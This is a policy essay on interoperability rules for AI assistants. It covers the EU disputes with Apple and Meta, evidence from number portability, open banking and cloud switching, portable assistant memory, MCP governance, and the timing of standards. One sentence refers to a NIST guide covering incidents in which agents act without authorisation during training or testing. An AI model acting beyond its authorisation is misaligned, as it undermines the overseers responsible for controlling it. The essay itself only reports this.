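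Apple blames the regulators for the delay of Siri AI in the EU. It says that over several months it proposed ways to launch Siri AI while safely supporting other companies' assistants, and that the Commission accepted none of them. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) reports that one proposal was an EU version that would have limited the data assistants could access. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the two sides had been in contact but blamed Apple. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying that Apple was unable to develop interoperability solutions that met essential EU privacy and security standards.

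Both sides agree that they talked and that Apple's proposals failed. They disagree about whether Apple could have offered something better, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the proposals in detail. The planned Mac launch suggests that EU privacy law in general isn't what stopped Apple, since that law applies to Macs too. The difference is that on the iPhone, Apple must give rivals the same access.

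The duty requires a gatekeeper to give rivals the same access its own services get. If Apple doesn't release an assistant with deep access to the iPhone, it has less to share, and European users get neither Apple's version nor a rival's equivalent. This hurts Apple too, since it makes the iPhone less attractive in Europe. The same tactic would be harder for Google, because Gemini already uses many of these features on Android and Google would have to take them away from existing users.

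### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta stopped allowing rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp after previously letting them in. Companies can reach WhatsApp users through an interface that Meta launched for businesses in 2018. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke used it to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp. Meta had encouraged this and given some AI companies technical support, according to the Turkish competition authority's findings in a parallel case, described in Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

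On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main service on WhatsApp was AI. The ban applied to new chatbots immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers' questions, but Meta AI became the only general-purpose assistant on the platform. The excluded companies faced the hold-up problem from Xie's model, in which developers build for a platform and its owner then changes the terms.

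In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. It used general competition law, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, rather than the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Meta replied that WhatsApp was not a key channel because people could reach AI assistants through app stores, websites and devices, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*. In March 2026, Meta offered to readmit rivals for a fee, but the Commission concluded that the fee seemed to exclude them as the ban had.

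On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal. The Commission has since published the full decision. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the decision rejects Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law.

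Meta's best argument is about who pays. Its spokesperson said that a small French bakery that pays to take croissant orders on WhatsApp would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI", according to Business Standard's *EU plans antitrust action, may force Meta to restore rival AI*. Chatbots can generate a lot of messages, and OpenAI, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, can pay for its own. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, answered that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but gave no details when she announced the order. A fee based on Meta's actual costs might have met both concerns, but it would have taken time to calculate, whereas the order just brought back the old conditions.

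The law treats Meta more strictly because it had previously allowed rival chatbots on WhatsApp. According to Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*, when a dominant company refuses access for the first time, regulators generally have to show that competitors can't do without that access. They can find an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it had already granted. This protects developers who relied on the old terms, but it may also discourage other platforms from opening voluntarily.

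### What an order secures, and at what price

A legal order can give an AI assistant capabilities that it can't get by imitating a human user, such as detecting its name while the phone is asleep. An order can also make investment safer. A company that builds an assistant for Android knows which functions Google must provide and by when, while Perplexity has to worry that Amazon may redesign a page or win its next argument in court.

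The most obvious harm is delay. Google has had to comply with the DMA since 7 March 2024, so if it meets the August 2027 deadline, rival assistants will have waited almost three and a half years for features that the Commission considers part of that duty. By then people may have settled on Gemini and given it years of memory, which none of the 11 features would transfer to a competitor. The WhatsApp order came faster, less than five months after the ban took full effect, partly because Meta only had to restore an existing interface. The Commission rarely uses such temporary orders because it first has to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm.

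The companies that gain from an order may also be large. Half of the complainants in the WhatsApp case are American AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*, although Ribera also pointed to about 6,700 AI start-ups in Europe that might benefit. People who choose ChatGPT over Meta AI inside WhatsApp may come to depend on OpenAI's assistant instead. Having the choice still limits lock-in as long as they can switch again, so the orders help most where several assistants stay available on the same phone or messaging service.

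Certification could narrow that choice. To qualify for Android's restricted features, a company may have to show that it keeps up with new kinds of attack and has procedures for testing its assistant's resilience. OpenAI can assign a department to this, but a start-up of ten people might spend months on it and then be suspended on Google's evidence. It would be fairer for the Commission to appoint the certifiers and the appeals body, and to let Google submit evidence but not make the decision. Small companies would still have to pay for security work, but they wouldn't have to convince their largest competitor that they are trustworthy.

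## Have earlier interoperability rules weakened dominant firms?

Earlier interoperability rules have lowered prices in some markets and brought new companies into others, but there is much less evidence that they shrank the largest firms. The EU's orders to Google and Meta are too recent to have shown results, so older rules are the best guide to their possible effects. Since 1993, US telephone companies have had to let business customers keep their toll-free numbers when they switch carriers, and banks in dozens of countries now share account data when a customer asks. More recently, the EU has made rules for messaging apps and cloud computing.

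An interoperability rule can succeed on one measure and fail on another, so its effects on prices, entry, switching and market shares need to be assessed separately. Prices can fall even if few people switch, because a supplier that fears losing customers has a reason to charge them less. New companies can also enter a market without taking customers from the leader.

### Toll-free numbers

In the 1980s, American businesses printed their toll-free numbers on stationery, business cards and advertisements. The three digits after the 800 prefix determined which telephone company carried the call, so a business that left AT&T for a competitor had to give up its number. On 1 May 1993, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), required a new switching system that let businesses keep their numbers when they changed companies.

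In *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, Viard measured how prices changed with portability. It wasn't obvious that they would fall, because the FCC made companies charge old and new customers the same price and the market was growing quickly. In such a market, companies may already keep prices low to win customers they can lock in, and portability weakens this incentive.

The main evidence comes from 219 new or revised contracts under which AT&T sold bundles of telephone services to large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Portability should have affected only the contracts that included toll-free calls. Average call prices in those contracts fell by 7.8%, with 3.4 points of the fall coming after the FCC's decision and 4.4 after portability began. Prices in the other contracts did not change significantly. Toll-free service made up about 31% of the average contract,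 so a 4.4% fall across the contract corresponds to a fall of about 14% (4.4 ÷ 0.31) in the price of toll-free calls. Viard found a fall of about the same size in the prices of toll-free services that AT&T and its main competitor, MCI, sold separately.

The comparison group makes the evidence on prices strong, but the evidence on market share is weaker. AT&T's share of the toll-free market fell from 80% in early 1990 to 67% in late 1994, but that period starts three years before portability began, and Viard doesn't estimate how much of the decline portability caused. There are no comprehensive data on how many businesses switched.

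Customers could also have had the lower prices sooner. According to Viard, the technology was available in 1987, but a court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed portability by six years.

### Mobile numbers

From 24 November 2003, US mobile carriers had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched carriers. In *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (2025), Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu combined 18 months of advertised prices with a survey of about 60,000 households and independent ratings of network quality. They estimate that plans became 5.4% cheaper, which saved a customer about $130 over a two-year contract.

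Portability began on the same day in every city in the study, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and anything else that made plans cheaper that winter could have added to the estimate. The estimated fall in prices also shrinks to 2.1% without the first two months and the last. Portability probably lowered prices, especially given Viard's result, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

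Customers moved to better networks, whether or not the carriers were smaller. Verizon, which had the best quality ratings, gained an average of 1.3 percentage points of market share across the cities. AT&T had the worst ratings and lost 4.2 points, although the two companies cut their prices by almost the same percentage. In San Francisco, AT&T had led with 36.3% of customers but lost first place to Verizon. In Pittsburgh, Verizon's share grew from 53.5% to 57%. In 15 of the 25 cities surveyed, the largest carrier in 2004 had a bigger share than the largest carrier in 2003. No new carriers entered during the study.

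### Open banking

A bank can see a customer's income, spending and missed payments, which gives it an advantage over other companies that want to offer that customer loans or financial advice. Open banking rules let customers share these records with other companies. By October 2021, 49 countries had adopted their main open banking policies.

In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) examined venture capital investment in fintech companies, which provide financial services through software, in 21 countries that adopted open banking at different times. After adoption, the number of investments rose by about a third and the amount invested roughly doubled. For the median country, this meant an increase from 19 deals a year to about 26. Investment didn't rise in cryptocurrency companies, which have little use for bank records, or in start-ups outside finance,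 so a general technology boom is an unlikely explanation.

But venture capital measures what investors hope for, and a start-up can raise money without winning many customers. The same study has more direct evidence from a British rule that, from 2017, required the nine largest banks to share the account data of businesses with annual sales below £25 million, if the business agreed. Babina and colleagues compared businesses on either side of that limit, with sales between £10 million and £40 million. The rule raised the chance that a business would borrow from a new lender in a given year by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 5.3%. Most of the new lenders weren't banks, and the businesses that borrowed from them paid less interest. But the gain went to businesses that had borrowed before. The researchers found no effect for those that hadn't, although policymakers often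 hope that open banking will help people and businesses without credit.

Many people in the UK now use open banking. Open Banking Limited, the body that reports on the British system, counted 18.8 million user connections and 40.2 million payments in June 2026. There are fewer users than connections, because Open Banking Limited can't tell when the same person uses several brands and so counts that person more than once.

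Most people still keep their bank. The Current Account Switch Service recorded just over a million switches in 2025, which Retail Banker International puts at less than 2.1% of the 51 million adults with a current account. The highest annual total was almost 1.5 million, in 2023. Nationwide, one of the nine large institutions that have to share their customers' data, had the largest net gain from switching between July and September 2025, at 41,450 customers. The digital bank Monzo was second, with 9,934.

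The largest banks did lose some market share. Credit Connect's *Banking competition is growing* reports that the share of personal accounts at the four biggest fell from 68% to 64% between 2018 and 2021, while the share at digital banks such as Monzo and Starling grew from 1% to 8%. Open banking may have contributed, but a customer can open an account with a digital bank without sharing any data from the old one. The figures also count accounts, and someone who opens one at Monzo may still have their salary paid into Barclays. The *Strategic Review of Retail Banking Business Models* by the FCA, the British financial regulator, found that large banks' profitability advantage over smaller challengers had narrowed. It pointed to competition on mortgage prices, new services and very low interest rates, which left large banks less room to save money on deposits.

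Open banking probably has little effect on the largest banks' market share because customers can benefit from it without switching banks. They can connect a budgeting app or borrow from a new lender and keep the same account.

### Messaging on WhatsApp

The Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp and Messenger to exchange messages with other services that ask to connect. Meta (2024) explains that those services must meet technical and security requirements and can reach only users who have opted in. In November 2025, Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) named BirdyChat and Haiket as the first two services to connect to WhatsApp, after more than three years of work with European messaging companies and the European Commission. WhatsApp users in Europe can exchange text, pictures, voice messages, videos and files with people on those two services. Group chats will follow once the other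 services are ready to support them.

Meta's announcement doesn't give user numbers for either service or an estimate of how many people will opt in. The only other evidence is anecdotal. A reviewer for Digitec, a Swiss retailer's magazine, found that Haiket offered only a waiting list and that WhatsApp keeps third-party chats off by default.

The default matters a lot. Suppose someone with 60 WhatsApp contacts moves to BirdyChat. If 5% of those contacts have turned the feature on, the new user can reach three of them from BirdyChat and has to keep WhatsApp for the other 57. The user can't fix this alone, because each contact has to change a setting. It is reasonable to ask users first, since another service may protect their messages less well or let in more spam. But as long as few people agree, WhatsApp keeps almost all of its network effect.

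Prices can't show whether this rule works, because WhatsApp is already free for its users. Two small services have entered, and there are no figures to suggest that people have left WhatsApp or that its share has changed.

### Cloud computing

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and includes rules on changing cloud suppliers. As adopted, it says suppliers may require no more than two months' notice from a customer. The old supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. Suppliers may charge no more for the switch than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. Companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure also have to help customers get comparable results from the new supplier.

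It is too early to judge the Act's effect on prices because switching charges haven't ended yet. Good figures on how many European customers have switched are also hard to find. The three largest suppliers lost a little global market share in the Act's first year, but the Act applies only in the EU and probably contributed little to that loss.

The rules will probably help some customers much more than others. A hospital that uses a cloud supplier only to store scans can copy the files to another supplier. But if its scheduling software depends on a database that only the old supplier offers, engineers have to rewrite part of the software, and a legal deadline doesn't reduce that work.

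### What the more successful rules had in common

| Rule | Prices | Entry | Switching | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US toll-free numbers | Fell about 14% | Not measured | No full data | AT&T fell, cause unclear |
| US mobile numbers | Fell 2–5% | None during the study | Towards better networks | Verizon rose, AT&T fell |
| Open banking | Lower interest for some small businesses | Rose | About 2% of UK adults change bank each year | Big UK banks fell slightly, cause unclear |
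| WhatsApp | Already free | Two small services | No figures | No figures |
| EU cloud switching | Charges end in 2027 | No clear effect yet | No figures | World share fell slightly, probably for other reasons |

Five rules are too few to prove what makes an interoperability rule work, and two of them are very new. Still, number portability and open banking share some features that the messaging and cloud rules lack.

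Phone and bank customers take simple, stable information with them to another provider. A phone number is a short string of digits that every carrier uses in the same way, and it will mean the same thing in ten years. A bank transaction is almost as simple, with a date, an amount and a payee. A cloud application, by contrast, can depend on hundreds of features of the system it runs on.

Someone other than the dominant firm can also check that the transfer works. A single call is enough to test a transferred phone number. Account data take more supervision, and the *Retail banking market investigation* by the CMA, the British competition authority, provided for a trustee to push the work forward on an agreed timetable. The CMA also published letters to banks about how they were carrying out the rules. Open Banking Limited now publishes monthly figures on how often the banks' connections are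 available (99.8% of the time in June 2026) and how fast they respond (349 milliseconds on average). These reports make it harder for banks to formally comply while offering a connection too slow to use.

Keeping a mobile number when switching carriers takes the user little effort. The transfer usually took two to three hours, and both carriers had to take part. When toll-free numbers became portable, the FCC also let large customers cancel their existing AT&T contracts, so businesses could switch without waiting years for those contracts to end. Someone who leaves WhatsApp, by contrast, depends on friends to do some of the work.

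Finally, customers need a competitor worth moving to as well as an easy way to switch. AT&T's mobile customers had Verizon, which charged for a better network. In Britain, switching banks is easy and people who use the switching service rate it highly, yet only about one adult in fifty changes bank each year. Perhaps the banks are too similar, or people are content where they are.

Number portability also had the advantage that telephone networks were already connected. A customer who moved from AT&T to Verizon could still call everyone, so the rule only had to let customers keep their numbers. A messaging rule first has to let people who switch services reach their contacts on the old one.

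### An assistant's memory compared with a phone number

The data and settings in an AI assistant are much harder to move than a phone number. A hospital that switches assistants would want to keep its saved instructions, its connections to other software, and what the old assistant has learned, for example that one surgeon never operates on Fridays.

Suppliers have no common format for an assistant's memory. One might store sentences, and another might store data that only its own software can read. Memory also changes with every conversation, so an export starts to go out of date the next day. The export can contain errors, such as a surgeon's old operating schedule, and may include details about patients and colleagues who never agreed to a transfer. Workflows are also hard to move, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

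Open banking is a better model than number portability for moving an AI assistant's memory. Customers share their transactions, and the new lender forms its own judgement from them. A regulator could likewise start by requiring suppliers to share raw data, such as past conversations, corrections, saved instructions and the list of connected tools, from which each new assistant would make its own inferences. Suppliers would then not have to agree on a format for the memory itself. The Data Act may already give business customers access to some of this data, since many AI products that run on a supplier's servers probably count as cloud services. But the Act lets suppliers withhold their trade secrets, and a supplier could argue that it owns whatever its assistant inferred.

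A regulator could test the transfer by measuring how well the new assistant performs with the imported memory. Suppose the hospital's old assistant handles 96 of 100 routine requests correctly, and a new one handles 76 without the memory and 91 with it. The transfer has then prevented 15 of the 20 additional errors that switching would have caused. A regulator could publish this figure for each pair of suppliers, much as Open Banking Limited publishes response times, although it would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed its model. As with phone numbers, the receiving company would have to take part.

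Delaying portability would do more damage with AI assistants than it did with toll-free numbers. Once toll-free numbers became portable, a business could move one it had used for ten years as easily as one it had used for a month. An assistant's memory keeps growing during the delay, and so does the work of moving and checking it.

Data sharing can also put pressure on people who would rather not share. In the British survey that Babina and colleagues used, people with concerns about sharing their data were less likely to use open banking. In their model, lenders assume that some customers who refuse to share have something to hide, and charge them more. With the numbers they consider realistic, even these customers are better off overall, because more lenders compete for them. A company could create the same pressure by giving discounts to people who hand over their AI assistant's memory,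 which contains far more intimate information.

AI assistants meet the last condition better than messaging apps do, because several are good enough to be worth switching to. But mobile customers moved to the best network, which in many cities was already the largest. If the most popular assistant is also the best, portable memory could help it grow. Its customers would still benefit from being able to leave, because that gives the supplier a reason to keep prices down.

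How far prices would fall is harder to predict. Viard studied a market where old and new customers paid the same price, as is roughly the case for people who pay list price for an AI subscription. A hospital that negotiates its own contract may pay more than a new customer, so portability should help it most, while new customers might lose some of their introductory discounts. The AI market is also growing faster than toll-free calling did, so suppliers already have a stronger reason to compete for new customers, and portability might lower prices less than it did in 1993.

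## Who controls AI standards, and can a standard lock everyone in?

Companies write most of the shared standards for AI agents themselves, without a mandate like those regulators imposed for phone numbers and bank data. This has been quick, but it lets them shape the standards around their own products. Even a standard that no company controls can hold everyone back if so many products depend on it that switching to a better one is too difficult.

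### How a specification becomes a standard

Sometimes a specification becomes a standard because enough people use it. MCP began this way. Before it, each AI company had its own method for connecting models to tools. GitHub, a site where developers share code, quotes Nick Cooper of OpenAI as saying these methods "just didn't get much traction". About a year after MCP's release, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, though no committee had voted on it. Market adoption is fast, but the specification's owner can still change it without anyone else's agreement.

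The owner can then hand the specification to an industry foundation, a nonprofit that manages the project's name, money and rules for contributors. Companies usually pay to join, and the foundation's charter determines how much say they get.

Formal standards bodies are older and usually slower, and they differ in who takes part. ISO and IEC, which publish joint standards on AI, give votes to national standards organisations, and a new ISO standard usually takes about three years. The ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, although companies can join its technical work. The IETF, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, has no paying members, and its participants take part as individuals and work towards "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. The W3C, which develops web standards, charges membership fees and requires companies in its working groups to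 license essential patents free of charge.

A specification can take more than one of these routes. HTTP started at the physics laboratory CERN, spread with the web, and later became an IETF standard. MCP has so far gone from market adoption to a foundation.

### Membership of the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Three companies provided its founding projects, according to the launch announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running AI agents. The three companies became Platinum members along with Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft.

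The Agentic AI Foundation has four levels of membership:

| Level | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, limited to eight members and now closed | A guaranteed board seat and direct input on new projects |
| Gold | $200,000 | A share in electing a Gold representative to the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | Taking part in working groups and nominating people to committees |
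| Associate | Free for approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies | Proposing working groups, but no vote or board seat |

Companies that don't yet belong to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more. In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed people from seven of the Platinum members, with a chair from Amazon and a treasurer from Google. One more person, from Shopify, represented all the Gold members. Board chair Nalley (2026) explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that a separate Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, reviews proposals for new projects. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings.

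The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho complained on a W3C mailing list that this looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, pointed out that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. That is a fair answer about the fees, but it doesn't address the cap on Platinum membership, which prevents a ninth company from buying a guaranteed seat for $350,000.

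The foundation has grown quickly below that top level. The launch announcement lists 49 members. Membership reached 146 by 24 February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), 190 in May (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and 247 in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). The eight companies with guaranteed seats have kept all of them, while their share of the membership has fallen from 16% to 3%.

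A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Some reports give 20 August, but the foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), carries the earlier date, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the move on 17 August. Google had already donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, so the protocol moved within that organisation.

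### Who decides on changes to MCP

According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but it doesn't decide what goes into MCP because each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction.

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol. A group of Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two of them are Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers. The project acknowledges that programmers call this role "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, with no term limit, and keep them if they change employers.

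The Lead Maintainers in November 2026 were David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Both work for Anthropic, as Model Context Protocol (2026) noted when Delimarsky took the role in April. At least two of the other six Core Maintainers, Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton, also work there. Anthropic therefore employs at least half of the Core Maintainers, including everyone who holds a veto. The rest include engineers from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

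The other companies' engineers can't change this arrangement by themselves. Under *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025), only the Lead Maintainers can propose new governance rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve them. With eight people voting, approval takes six votes, so Anthropic's four would need at least two others. If one Lead Maintainer leaves, the remaining one appoints the successor. The Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects must also approve any change to the governance rules, which is a check on the Lead Maintainers but doesn't cover what they put in the protocol.

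The donation changed MCP's legal home but not who has technical control over it. MCP is now part of that legal entity, whose policies cover its trademarks, and contributors keep the copyright in their work but license it for anyone to use. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed the decision-making hierarchy in July 2025, before the donation, and Anthropic promised in December that the hierarchy would "remain unchanged". Four months later, Soria Parra told the maintainers' roundtable that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance, though he said the foundation had brought more direct feedback from companies that use MCP.

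Nalley credits the neutral foundation with making possible the work between OpenAI and Anthropic on MCP Apps, the extension for showing buttons and forms, which came out in January 2026. But engineers from the two companies had published a joint proposal for it in November 2025, before the donation, so they could evidently cooperate without the foundation.

Anyone may implement MCP, as an open standard requires. On paper, no single company can change it alone, because the vetoes belong to two people rather than to their employer, Anthropic. That is little reassurance for a customer who worries about Anthropic's influence.

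Anthropic's competitors are better protected, because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could refuse to adopt a version of MCP that Anthropic's employees had changed to favour Claude, or could copy the specification and develop it under another name. They have enough users to make tool builders follow them. An eight-person firm that sells a customs tool has no such leverage, so it has to support whatever the makers of the large assistants agree on.

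### Ways to dominate an open standard

The most obvious way for a company to influence a standard is to supply its maintainers, often without intending any harm. Maintaining a protocol takes a lot of time, and large companies can pay employees to do it, but those employees know their own company's products best. When Clare Liguori of Amazon became a Core Maintainer, Soria Parra welcomed her knowledge of running agents for large numbers of developers. That knowledge is useful, but none of the Core Maintainers is there to represent users such as a clinic with one part-time technician.

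A company can also follow a standard and add private extensions that only its own products understand. Microsoft did this with Kerberos, a login standard that MIT developed and the IETF published. The standard includes a field for information about what a user may do, but doesn't specify what the field should contain. In Windows 2000, Microsoft used it to list each user's groups in a format it had not published. Windows computers could still log in through another company's Kerberos server, but Windows file servers relied on the extra data to decide which files a person could open. This gave customers a strong reason to buy Microsoft's login server. Microsoft later published the format, but under terms that barred others from implementing it. In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by withholding information that competing servers needed to work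 with Windows, including how Windows manages users and groups.

An AI company could do much the same with an extension to MCP. If the most popular assistant ranked tools higher for supporting its private way of showing forms, tool makers would adopt it. Their products would then work less well with other assistants, even though every message still complied with the standard.

Patents can give a company power over a standard that it doesn't maintain. Contributors to MCP must use the Apache licence, which lets everyone use any of a contributor's patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. A company that never contributes grants no such right, so it could wait until thousands of products depend on a feature covered by its patent and then demand payment from their makers.

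The last source of control is deciding which products count as trustworthy. Nalley reports that MCP's maintainers are considering "registry-based trust", along with tests of whether software follows the specification, because clients and servers now connect without prior arrangement. If assistants connect only to servers in a registry, whoever runs the registry can keep a competitor out without changing the protocol. Google's role in certifying rival assistants on Android raises the same concern, and an independent operator would be better for the registry too.

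### Why nobody moves to a better standard

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether an industry can get stuck with an old standard when everyone would prefer a new one, a problem they called excess inertia.

Suppose that a new agent protocol would save an online shop and its billing company $30,000 each if both adopted it. A company that adopts it alone loses $60,000, because it has rebuilt its software and its partner can't read the messages. Both companies want the new protocol, but neither knows what the other thinks, and each puts the chance that the other would follow at 50%. If the shop goes first, its expected result is

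0.5 × $30,000 − 0.5 × $60,000 = −$15,000

so it waits. The billing company does the same calculation and waits too. Between them they lose the $60,000 that they would have saved by moving together.

The shop would go first only if it thought the chance that its partners would follow was better than two in three. That threshold is harder to reach with more partners. If the shop gains only when five partners all follow, and each is 90% likely to do so, the chance that all five will is about 59% (0.9⁵), so the shop still waits.

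In Farrell and Saloner's model, the trap depends on this uncertainty. If the two companies have the same preferences and know it, the shop can move first, confident that the billing company will follow. They could also tell each other what they want, and a foundation where competitors meet every two weeks is a good place to do that. But talking solves the problem only when the companies want the same thing. If one of them benefits from the old protocol, Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make inertia worse. In a 1986 paper, they described the opposite danger, in which new users rush to a new standard and strand the people who still depend on the old one.

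### Keyboards and internet routing

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of excess inertia. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster typing on Dvorak's layout paid for retraining within ten days of full-time work. If those results are right, offices around the world have wasted money for decades by keeping QWERTY.

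Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found it weak. The Navy study had poor controls, and Dvorak himself, who served as the Navy's expert on such studies, may have had a part in it. In a 1956 study for the US government, typists needed about 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout. After that, they improved less than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Later research found that it had little or no advantage over QWERTY.

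Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case, at least about keyboards. An old standard is a trap only if a better one is worth the cost of switching, and nobody has shown that for Dvorak's layout. David's wider point, that early accidents can decide which standard wins, still stands. But people who call MCP or A2A the next QWERTY need to name a better protocol and estimate the cost of moving to it.

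Internet routing is a stronger example, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) uses it to warn that agents could become locked into poor infrastructure. The Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989, lets each network announce to its neighbours which internet addresses it can reach, but the original protocol has no way to check whether the announcement is true. In 2008 a Pakistani telephone company that meant to block YouTube inside Pakistan accidentally announced a route to YouTube's addresses. Networks elsewhere accepted it, which took the site offline for much of the world. In 2012 the IETF published a system for checking who may announce an address, but it took until 2024 for half of the routes under the older addressing system to have the records it needs. A network that pays for the checks gets much of the benefit only if others take part, so each has a reason to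 wait.

The difference between keyboards and routing matters for AI agents. If an old agent protocol is just awkwardly formatted, software can translate it, and the universal adapters that Marro and Torr describe would make that easy. But an adapter can't supply information the old protocol never carried, such as proof that someone authorised a refund request. Lock-in is therefore most dangerous where a standard lacks a security feature that only works when everyone has it.

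### Setting a standard early or late

An early standard is easy to adopt because few products need to change, and it can prevent the market from splitting into incompatible groups. But its designers know the least about what people will need, as the later removal of sessions from MCP showed.

The US government once chose a network standard too early. From 1990 it required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, an elaborate family of protocols from ISO. Universities and companies meanwhile kept using the internet's simpler protocols, TCP/IP, which already worked. NIST, the government standards agency that had written the requirement, dropped it in 1995.

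A late standard can draw on more experience, but by then many products depend on the old arrangements. The internet engineer David Clark suggested that the best time to write a standard is after most of the research but before companies invest heavily. With AI agents, there may be hardly any time between the research and the investment. A2A got its first stable version in March 2026, and by August Huawei was using it to connect its phone assistant with apps, so a flaw discovered next year will be in phones as well as data centres.

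The best time to add a feature to a standard probably depends on the feature. Features such as forms and long-running tasks can start as optional extensions and become part of the core once several companies have used them. Identity and proof of authorisation should come early, because people are slow to add them afterwards, as happened with internet routing.

Designers can also make it easier to leave a standard. Version and capability negotiation, which MCP and A2A both have in some form, helps with excess inertia because a company can keep the old protocol until its partners switch. Suppose the shop can support both protocols for an extra $10,000. It gains $20,000 if the billing company follows and loses only the $10,000 if not. At a 50% chance, the expected gain is now $5,000, so the shop adopts the new protocol first.

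The drawback is that old versions can survive for years. An attacker may even make two modern programs fall back on an old version with weaker security. A sunset date, after which software stops accepting the old version, addresses this and lets every company know when the others will move. It only works if people believe the date will be enforced. If the largest assistants keep supporting the old version because a few important customers need it, everyone else will keep it too. A sunset date also hurts organisations that update slowly, such as a hospital whose scheduling supplier has gone out of business, so they need long notice. MCP's promise to keep deprecated sampling working for at least a year gives a start-up plenty of time but a hospital little.

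### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST now leaves the choice of agent protocols to industry. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February 2026, sets out three lines of work. NIST will help industry develop agent standards and support American leadership in international standards bodies. It will encourage open-source protocols that their communities develop and maintain. It will also research the security and identity of agents. The agency asked for comments on agent security by March and on agent identity by April, and planned meetings with particular industries about barriers to adopting AI.

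The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which launched the initiative, had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October. Under the new name, it and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The ten voluntary practices cover incidents in which agents act without authorisation during training or testing, and they don't set rules for how products from different companies connect.

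NIST's work on identity is closer to what the protocols need. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) continued the subject in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. These are blog posts, so no company has to follow them, but they address the question that MCP and A2A leave open in the refund example, where the billing company can't tell whether anyone at the shop approved the payment.

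NIST can also write a first draft and let others finish it. One group in its AI consortium prepares "zero drafts" on testing and evaluating AI systems and submits them to industry-run standards bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. A zero draft on agent identity would give smaller companies a starting text that no AI supplier had written.

This approach avoids repeating the OSI mistake because NIST isn't forcing anyone to buy an untested protocol, but it does little to change who writes the protocols. The plan to encourage open-source maintenance could help if the government paid maintainers who don't work for the largest AI companies, but the February announcement included no money for that.

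## Does connecting AI systems make failures and attacks spread?

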